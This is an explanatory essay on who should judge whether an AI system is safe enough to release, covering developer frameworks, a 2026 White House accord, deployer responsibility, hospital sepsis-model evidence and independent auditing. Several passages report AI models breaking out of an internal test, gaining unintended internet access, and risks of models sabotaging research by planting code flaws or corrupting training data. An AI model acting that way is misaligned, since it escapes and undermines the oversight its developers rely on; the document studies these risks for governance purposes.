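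The outside check on these decisions is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Since April 2026 the trust has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. None of these powers lets it block a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has separate sections on Risk Report procedures, how Anthropic selects external reviewers and what those reviewers can see.

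In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, rather than relying on that finding alone.

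Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, takes a similar approach in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches a critical capability level, a body within the company reviews a safety case before the company releases the model. The company also extended this method to large-scale internal use. The safety case has to show that the company has reduced the risks to a "manageable" level, which is no more exact than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized".

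Each of the three companies therefore has a procedure that ends in a decision about residual risk, which many deployers lack. But an outsider could not use any of these written standards to work out whether a particular decision was right, and the people who make the decisions answer mainly to their own boards.

### The White House accord, layer by layer

The accord of September 2026 does not seem to supply what the companies' frameworks lack. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

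Each company agrees to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
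3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the people who run the controls and receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors. It also ensures that someone fixes the problems they identify.

No one at any of these layers has to decide that a model is safe enough to release. The first layer comes closest to the risk, since a company that monitors a dangerous capability presumably has some idea of how much is too much. But the accord does not require the company to set a limit or to hold back a model that exceeds it. The internal team and the external auditor both check whether the controls work as the company intended. If the pharmacy chain intended its filter to stop 80% of harmful answers and it did, an auditor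 would have to report that the control was operating as intended, even though about 20 harmful answers a month would still reach customers.

The board committee is the most likely place for a safety judgment. The accord gives it a duty to oversee and to see that problems are fixed, and on a generous reading, a model whose remaining risk is too high is one of those problems. The committee is independent, hears from everyone and has some authority over executives, so it could reasonably judge whether a model is safe enough if the company also gave it the power to refuse a release. But nothing in the four layers requires a company to delay a launch while problems are fixed, so the release decision stays with whoever already makes it at each company.

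This may be deliberate. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start" at the signing, and the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

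The accord itself set no dates. The White House published some on 3 December 2026, after its AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
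| Announce a plan and schedule for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order is also slightly awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to be checked against, and it will write those standards itself. An auditor could usefully spend January learning how the company works, but could not yet say whether the controls meet the standards.

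The White House also describes the auditor's task more loosely than the accord does. According to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That sounds broader than checking whether controls work, but monitoring safety is different from deciding whether it is sufficient. The board committee's first meeting has a narrower purpose, to review the company's compliance with the accord. A committee could do that thoroughly without discussing whether any particular model should be on the market.

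### Commercial pressure

The most common objection to letting developers decide is that they have a lot to gain from deciding "yes". A developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks, while much of the harm from releasing too early would fall on other people. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argues that competition between developers is driving unsafe decisions whose consequences the American public bears. Duball reports that he calls for legal liability and regulation to change this.

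There is some evidence of this pressure. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident. In company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. This is one newspaper's account of one company, but it matches the failure critics would predict. The companies also take account of rivals in their own rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards more protective. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

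Developers' replies vary in quality. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the signing that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". That may be true in the long run, but it's hard to reconcile with the emails. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, gave a more specific reply after reports in 2025 that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The Decoder quotes him as saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He could be right, since an automated test might find in a day what a person would find in a month. Outsiders can tell little from the length of a review, and would need to know what the shorter reviews missed.

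The better reply is that developers sometimes do stop. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links that month's tighter safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Such pauses are expensive, so they are evidence that a developer can act against its short-term interest. But each followed a failure of containment, and only the early evidence about Astra suggests that a developer slowed down because of a problem that had not yet happened.

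In its policy proposals, OpenAI asks for collective action among the leading developers and for "government interventions that shift incentives", so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. It would have less need to ask if it were confident of resisting commercial pressure alone. The public also seems to doubt that developers' good intentions are enough. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

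### Rules that the company can rewrite

A developer that sets its own limits can also change them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Some changes were only clarifications, but others mattered more. For example, Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause and, in May 2026, revised its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons.

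A smaller episode from 2024 shows the difficulty more clearly. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

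All of this may have been sensible, and three days is not much. Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, which a less scrupulous company might not have done. But the same company wrote the rule, broke it, judged the breach harmless and relaxed the rule. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chief pharmacist had promised to review the assistant if harmful answers passed 30 a month, then raised the limit to 40 when the count reached 35. She might have a good reason, but people would reasonably want more than her word for it.

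Anthropic defends its revisions by calling the policy a "living document" and noting that it logs every change in public, usually with a marked-up comparison against the previous version. OpenAI's experience supports the case for flexibility. Had it kept the rules it wrote in December 2023, it would have been applying a framework it now considers obsolete to models that can hack autonomously. Revisions can also tighten a policy, as Anthropic's did when it gave the trust a say over external reviewers. Freezing the thresholds would therefore be a poor solution. A more useful safeguard would be to require someone who doesn't benefit from a looser limit to approve each change.

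Anthropic has also separated what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do, presumably because some precautions make sense only if competitors take them too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that the two lists can differ. But he thinks Anthropic should be trying very hard to do at least what it says everyone should have to do, and he doesn't expect the current policy to bring that about. The disagreement is over whether one company's restraint reduces the total risk or mostly lets less careful rivals take the market, which neither side can easily test.

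### Uses that the developer never sees

The last objection is that although a developer knows its model well, it knows little about its customers' circumstances. It can't easily tell how many people rely on the pharmacy's assistant or whether a pharmacist reads the answers first, and the safety judgment depends partly on facts like these.

Developers can learn something about how their models are used. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to filter requests and answers as they happen and to check for threats afterwards. It also planned to vet partners who wanted adjusted safeguards, considering how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use was. Vetting of this kind lets a developer judge a particular use, but it suits only a small number of unusual requests, because a company with hundreds of thousands of business customers could hardly investigate each one. It also doesn't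 help with open-weight models that customers run on their own machines, because the developer can't see how they are used.

OpenAI's reply is that governments should require developers, model hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This is reasonable for cybersecurity, because each party has its own systems to protect. It fits the pharmacy less well, because no single party controls everything that leads to harm there. The model occasionally gets doses wrong, the filter misses a fifth of the errors and the customer can't check the answer.

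The developers' frameworks also do not cover most everyday harm. They concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which the developer's judgment matters most and the details of a customer's business usually matter less. A model could pass every review at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and still give a parent the wrong dose of a child's painkiller, because that mistake would fall far below their thresholds.

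## The view that the deploying organisation should decide, alone or with its suppliers

On this view, the deploying organisation should judge whether an AI system is safe enough because it knows the setting. The pharmacy chain, for example, knows most of what the developer can't see about how customers use the assistant. One version of the view leaves the judgment to the deployer alone, while a more cautious one keeps the deployer primarily responsible but also gives its suppliers duties, mainly to pass on what they know.

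### Why safety depends on use

*AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for looking at the setting. They argued that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe is meaningful only after specifying where and how it will be used.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may contain only a deadline, a request to click and the link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. An email provider that scans links can check the page and block the message. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude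 that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model.

Safety engineers have long taken a similar view of accidents. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) trace their discipline to about 1950 and say that its practitioners assess a product in the place where it will operate. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Engineers therefore need to know where the robot will be used before they can choose between these safeguards.

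Some standards allow engineers to assess a component without knowing its final use. McDermid and colleagues think this is harder than it sounds. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone or in several other arrangements. Clearing the motor for general use meant analysing every arrangement, which is more work than analysing one specific car. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so clearing it for general use would be harder still.

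### How far the argument reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor claimed less than people sometimes attribute to them. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they thought its argument applied less strongly to accidents. They set aside the harm from people relying on flawed models for legal or medical advice, and said it makes sense to study models to understand that kind of harm. The pharmacy's assistant belongs in this category. They also named exceptions within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

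They also did not conclude that deployers should decide. They called the question of responsibility "extremely messy" and argued that developers, who profit from good uses of their models, should morally bear some of the cost of bad ones. To argue that deployers should judge safety because it depends on the setting, one must also assume that they can find out enough about the model.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published in May 2024, accepted many of the essay's points but rejected its title. It argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the finished system or its setting, and that working out which takes skill. Events since then have mostly supported the reply. When OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test in 2026, they had no deployer or customers. A model's tendency to get round controls can also carry over to every organisation that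 uses the model.

AI agents have also strengthened the argument from context. An agent could do far more damage with permission to change prescriptions than if it could only check whether a medicine is in stock. The deployer usually grants these permissions, so it is well placed to judge how much harm a misbehaving agent could do. It needs the developer's help to judge how likely the agent is to misbehave.

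### The accountability horizon

Deployers often can't get that help. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the limit of what one organisation can see of the others involved in its system. A firm usually knows the companies it has contracts with, but may understand little about companies even one or two steps further away.

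Suppose the pharmacy chain had bought its assistant from a software company that used a cloud provider to access another company's model. The chain would have a contract with the software company, but it might not know who developed the model, which filters the cloud provider applied, or whether either had changed something last week.

The horizon makes a deployer's judgment harder. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a fault in one company's service spreads to every product built on it, and that a customer who notices odd behaviour may struggle to trace its source. Testing the parts separately isn't enough, because statistical guarantees may not hold for the combined system. The chain of suppliers can also change between requests if the result of one step determines which service handles the next. And a customer has little power to demand answers from a large provider, because it depends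 on the provider much more than the provider depends on it.

A simple example is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user types a question. As *Position is Power* (2025) explains, each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt but can't see the others' prompts. If the software company had told the assistant to keep answers short, the pharmacy chain might find that the assistant kept leaving out warnings about children's doses, and not know why.

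Researchers who study the industry have trouble seeing these links too. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used over 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They started from 36 large model providers, so their map covers those companies more fully than the businesses that use the models. It also leaves out private deals that don't appear in public documents. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, add that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that help people find and correct faults in conventional ones.

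Safety engineering, which gives the argument from context much of its authority, also shows why the horizon matters. Engineers often work backwards from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, to the faults that could cause it. McDermid and colleagues note that this requires access to the design, so developers do much of the analysis, with independent scrutiny. Engineers also look for a single cause that could defeat two safeguards. If the pharmacy's assistant and the filter that checks it both ran on the same underlying model, both might misread the same dose, and the chain could not allow for this unless somebody told it about the shared model.

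A deployer can find some errors without knowing how the model works. A pharmacy chain, for example, can count the wrong answers in its own conversations. This works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. If the chain has 200,000 conversations a month, an error that happens once in a million conversations would appear about once every five months, and the chain would probably learn of it from an injured customer. A developer that serves thousands of businesses may have seen the same error many times.

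### Where engineers think the responsibility lies

Developers who expect deployers to judge safety have some reason to tell them what they need to know. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) found that many engineers do expect this but have little contact with the people they are relying on. The study drew on interviews with 27 people from four continents who worked on AI, all but one of them men. They included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects.

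The participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm. But they almost always regarded dealing with it as someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team. Three of them worked at different distances from the eventual user:

- A university researcher had developed a general method for improving models. Asked about worrying uses, he could think only of the ways in which people can abuse any machine learning.
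- An engineer built demonstrations of machine translation from existing parts. He expected the next engineer to know about bias in the output, and believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".
- A technical lead made virtual-reality products for defence companies. His firm vetted its customers, but he was glad that programme managers dealt with them so that he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

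The third case fits poorly with the expectation that the people closest to the user will take responsibility. The technical lead was much closer to the user than the other two, but he still left the social questions to colleagues.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity is useful, but it can make ignorance of other people's work seem like good professional practice. Growth has a similar effect. One participant knew all his clients and was confident that none of them did harm, but he expected to lose track of them once he had 10,000.

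Some participants did act when they could see how people would use their work. One watched a client's videos of garment workers on 15-hour shifts and realised that the system the client wanted would report workers who were only taking a break. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. This supports the argument from context, because she saw the problem in the videos, not in the model.

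The sample is small and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. The interviewees build AI, so their answers show that some builders expect the deployer to make the judgment, but not whether deployers make it.

### Hospitals as a test case

Hospitals should be unusually good at judging AI for themselves. They employ experts in harm to patients, they record each patient's outcome, and many have used predictive software for years. If hospitals struggle to judge AI, a pharmacy chain will probably do worse.

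The best-known case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, provided a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

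At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model performed as follows:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays flagged by the model | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Flagged stays in which the patient had sepsis | 843 (12% of those flagged) |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67% of all cases) |

The researchers also calculated the model's area under the curve, which was 0.63. This means that, given one randomly chosen patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

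The study covered one health system and compared scores with past records, so it did not test whether alerts improved care. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it. In 2022 the company released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 figures are therefore weak evidence about Epic's current product. But in making its objection, Epic conceded the main point of the argument from context, that a hospital can't rely on results from elsewhere.

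In the Michigan figures, the model flagged 183 patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, or one such patient for every 38 stays flagged. Whether that made it good enough to use depended on the hospital. A hospital with plenty of nurses might think 38 checks worthwhile for a chance to treat one patient sooner. A hospital with too few might find that staff began to ignore the alerts, including the correct ones. Only someone who knows the ward can decide whether to use the model, and they need the local numbers first.

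Many hospitals haven't measured how well their models work on their own patients. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% got models from the supplier of their health-record software, 61% had checked their models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals that were more profitable, belonged to a larger system or built their own models were more likely to check. Poorer, independent hospitals that buy all their models are therefore the least likely to know how well those models work on their patients.

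The situation seems to be improving. In the 2024 round of the survey, roughly four in five hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated it for accuracy, and about three in four said they evaluated it for bias. But these are self-reports, and a "yes" could mean a study like Michigan's or a quick, informal check. Neither shows that anyone then decided whether the error rate was acceptable.

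US health regulators have put a version of the deployer view into law. Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required suppliers of certified health-record software to show users 31 facts about each predictive model. These include the model's purpose, the uses to avoid, the data used to build it and its test results. The rule sets no minimum quality, so users are supposed to judge from these facts whether the model is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

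A rule like this moves the accountability horizon a little further away, but it has gaps. A supplier can comply by stating that no information is available about tests on data from outside the original source, the kind of test that exposed the sepsis model's weakness. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. Without them, each hospital would have to obtain the same facts through its contract, and a small hospital has little bargaining power with Epic.

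The hospital evidence partly supports the view that deployers should decide. Local testing found something the supplier's figures had not shown, and only the hospital could weigh the result against its staffing. But it took a university hospital with its own researchers to do the testing. If regulators left the decision to every deployer without help, many would have to decide with very little evidence.

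### Keeping the deployer responsible and giving suppliers duties

The amended position is meant to fix this weakness. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) considers how regulators could give each organisation in the chain distinct responsibilities. The fullest recent version is *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which examines UK rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services as well as the EU's AI Act. It argues that the regulated firm that uses an AI system, such as a bank, should remain "the primary responsible actor". The firm can't control everything an agent does, but it runs the service in which the agent acts.

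They also think it is unfair and ineffective to regulate only that firm. The bank may not learn of a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential or doesn't know about it either. Or the risk may arise only when two companies' technologies interact, so nobody could have known about it before the bank started using the system. In that case, the customer may be harmed even if every company made reasonable choices.

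However, ignorance has not worked well as a defence. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that a poorly understood model was the cause. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

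Reed and colleagues describe three ways to draw suppliers in:

- Regulators can require firms to obtain certain terms from their suppliers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already does this for outsourced IT. A supplier must disclose developments that could seriously affect its service, cooperate with the regulator, and give the firm and its auditors access to data and premises. Cloud companies responded by offering special terms for financial customers.
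- Regulators can publish guidance on what firms should ask their suppliers. Suppliers would not have to answer, but would find it harder to refuse.
- Governments can regulate important suppliers directly. Since 2025 the UK Treasury has had the power to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with various scenarios and rehearse their response to incidents.

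The first route looks the most useful for safety judgments, because the information goes to the firm that has to make them. But Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making promises about agents whose behaviour they can't predict. The third route instead protects the financial system from disruption, so a model that was always available but often gave bad advice would not clearly breach its rules.

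Under these proposals the deployer makes the safety judgment. Reed and colleagues list this among the firm's governance tasks. They say the firm needs a process for evaluating whether a risk is justifiable when it can't prevent that risk completely. They suggest that, for now, an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. The pharmacy's assistant would pass because it does better than the telephone line. It would pass even if a printed leaflet did better than the assistant, so the standard makes the judgment easier partly by leaving out the leaflet.

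An organisation can also have a process without naming a person who must decide. Reed and colleagues cite a review by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, of the first risk assessments that online platforms produced under a new safety law. It found that many platforms had not clearly named who was responsible for the assessment.

The amended position also has an incentive problem. A firm that monitors its system closely collects evidence of its own failures that regulators can use against it. A firm that monitors very little can more plausibly say it didn't know. Reed and colleagues warn that firms "will naturally prefer ignorance" if knowledge arrives too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish responsibility. Stating suppliers' duties would not change this. The regulator would have to be more lenient with a firm that looked for problems and reported them than with one that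 never looked.

Microsoft funded the research and, as a large AI supplier, benefits from the idea that its customers are primarily responsible. But the authors also argue that the regulation covering customers should extend to their suppliers, which Microsoft has less reason to welcome, so the funding is not a strong reason to discount their conclusions.

### What a responsibility matrix assigns

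Companies that want to divide duties among themselves often start from the shared-responsibility model used in cloud computing. The cloud provider secures its data centres and core software, and the customer secures whatever it puts there, including its passwords and settings. This works fairly well for security because most tasks clearly belong to one side, but the pharmacy's risks are harder to assign to one side.

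A responsibility matrix is a more detailed version. It lists people along one side and the stages of the work along the other, and each cell records how involved that person is at that stage. Kim and colleagues include one in their prototype for third-party assurance. Its six roles are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities, and its stages run from deciding whether to build a system to monitoring it in use. "Deployers" here means the staff who test a system and fit it into existing work, not the whole deploying organisation.

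The researchers left the cells blank in the published version because the right division may differ from one system to another. An assessor uses the matrix to decide whom to question about what, then grades the system against a list of good practices and writes a report.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents that a large private firm had already withdrawn, and they interviewed four of the firm's employees. The other, which was still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also gave six specialists in assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation of the prototype and asked for their opinions.

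In the trials, an employee said that the labelling tool's developers had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". A staff member who used the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. The trials also showed that responsibility is not neatly divided in practice. Several people held more than one role, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, so some knowledge had left with earlier staff. Some of the specialists suggested adding a role for integrators when a company uses another firm's model.

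This is early evidence that the prototype can find faults, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that using the matrix makes a system safer. They didn't collect data on how the two systems performed or interview anyone from the affected communities.

As published, the matrix assigns the tasks around the safety judgment and not the judgment itself. The closest it comes is the testing stage, which Kim and colleagues define as determining whether a model performs "well enough for deployment". But a cell at that stage would show only that someone was involved, and four people could be involved without any of them having to decide. A company could fix this by adding a row for the decision. An invented matrix for the pharmacy might look like this:

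| Task | Developer | Chain's technical team | Chief pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model's answers about medicines | Does it | Checks results | Receives results |
| Set the filter's threshold | Advises | Does it | Approves |
| Count harmful answers each month | Reports known faults | Does it | Receives the count |
| Switch the assistant off | Not involved | Does it when told | Gives the order |
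| Decide whether 20 harmful answers a month are acceptable | Supplies evidence | Supplies evidence | Decides and gives reasons |

The last row makes the chief pharmacist the evaluative owner, provided she has the evidence and authority that the other rows are supposed to give her. Without that row, every task in the matrix would still be assigned, but everyone in the chain could complete their tasks without anyone judging whether the assistant was safe enough.

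The interview questions in the prototype are more useful here than the matrix. Assessors ask deployers how they decided the model was ready for use, and can ask leaders what risk thresholds they have set and what would make them shut the system down. An organisation where no one is responsible for evaluation would have trouble answering these questions. But it might never face them, because assessment is voluntary. One of the six specialists, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams often know the business context better.

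## The view that an independent auditor should reach a verdict

That lawyer's doubt has not held for the largest AI developers. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let an outside group examine their most capable internal models, and the White House accord now commits six companies to engaging an independent auditor or evaluator. An auditor is appealing because developers profit from the models they judge and most deployers can't test a model properly. An auditor who has seen the developer's files and gains nothing from a launch might judge better than either.

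*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits. Its 48 contributors do not all endorse every claim in it. Some work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions.

### What auditors would check

Under the plan, auditors would verify specific claims, such as the amount of computing power a company says it used to train a model. They would also evaluate the company's systems and practices against a standard, which could be its own safety policy, a law or the industry's best practice. Auditors would need access to information that the company doesn't publish. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

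Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a finding about one system can be true and still mislead. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it:

- The auditor checks the flagship product and misses a riskier system, such as an internal tool with wider permissions.
- The company changes a filter, a system prompt or a model's tools after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product.
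- Parts that are safe separately are unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them when software strings its actions into a long task.
- The company guards its public service well but stores the model's parameters badly. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the safeguards.

An audit finding can quickly go out of date. When the pharmacy chain raised its filter's threshold, harmful answers doubled, and an audit from the week before would still have given the old figure. To address this, auditors under the plan would state the conditions on which each finding depends, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions no longer held.

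Under this plan, auditors would assess only developers, not the whole chain. Brundage and colleagues start with developers because a safer model benefits every product built on it, and because an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. Auditing developers would help the small hospitals that can't test the models they buy, since they could rely on a shared assessment. They would still have to find out how the model performs on their own patients, and Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk settings need separate assessments.

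### Four levels of assurance

A two-week test and a two-year investigation can't support the same conclusions, so the plan grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL).

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Whether the company's account of that system contains fairly visible errors |
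| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems with every safeguard removed, some of their inner workings, test records, and staff from several departments | Whether internal tests happened as described and whether practice matches policy |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and any area of concern | Whether there are subtle errors, with some protection against deliberate deception |
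| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Whether the company is deceiving the auditor in any way that matters |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already carry out AAL-1 and would be able to carry out AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out AAL-3 or AAL-4. For now, an auditor has a reasonable chance of catching a developer's honest mistakes but is much less likely to catch a lie.

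The assurance level describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A developer that advertised its "AAL-2 audit" without the conclusion would tell buyers nothing about risk, but many buyers would probably find the label reassuring. Financial auditors have struggled with a similar misunderstanding for years, because the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is more than auditors are asked to establish.

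### Whether the auditor would accept the risk

Under the plan, an auditor's verdict is mostly about whether the company's claims are true. Auditors also judge conformity with standards, and at the higher levels they estimate how much risk the company as a whole poses. The definition of an audit doesn't require them to decide whether that risk is acceptable or whether the company should release a model. Brundage and colleagues describe auditing as a complement to companies' own safety work and to regulation, and say auditors need meaningful standards to work from.

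In practice, an auditor could find it hard to check conformity without also judging safety. To check OpenAI against its promise that risks will be "sufficiently minimized", for example, an auditor has to decide what is sufficient. The plan also calls for auditors to define their own criteria where necessary, instead of accepting the company's. An auditor who included a limit on harmful answers in those criteria would be deciding how much risk is tolerable.

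Even then, the company could read a bad report and release the model anyway. The plan relies on others to impose consequences. Insurers could charge more, government buyers could insist on an audit, and customers could go elsewhere. These pressures may work, but an insurer that refuses cover is judging its own risk, which may differ a lot from the risk to a parent with a sick child.

### How METR described its role in 2024

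The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) already does this kind of work, studying whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR says it publishes its findings so that the public, governments and companies "can make informed decisions", which leaves the decisions to them.

In 2024 METR corrected the belief that it had audited OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described the early work on both models as informal pilots or research collaborations, and gave several reasons why it did not amount to oversight. Confidentiality agreements covered everything, so METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a decision about deployment. The evaluators also had too little access, since OpenAI did not let them test the final version of GPT-4 or train the model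 further, which might have brought out hidden abilities.

These reasons imply that an auditor needs freedom to publish, a connection to the decision, and adequate access. METR has since gained a great deal of access and a fair amount of freedom to publish, but its connection to the decision has barely changed.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, both already in public use, posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It based its case on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its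 reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own staff, sample data from earlier tests and interviews with key employees. The reviewers asked, among other things, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. They also compared the public version with the full one and found the redactions justified on balance.

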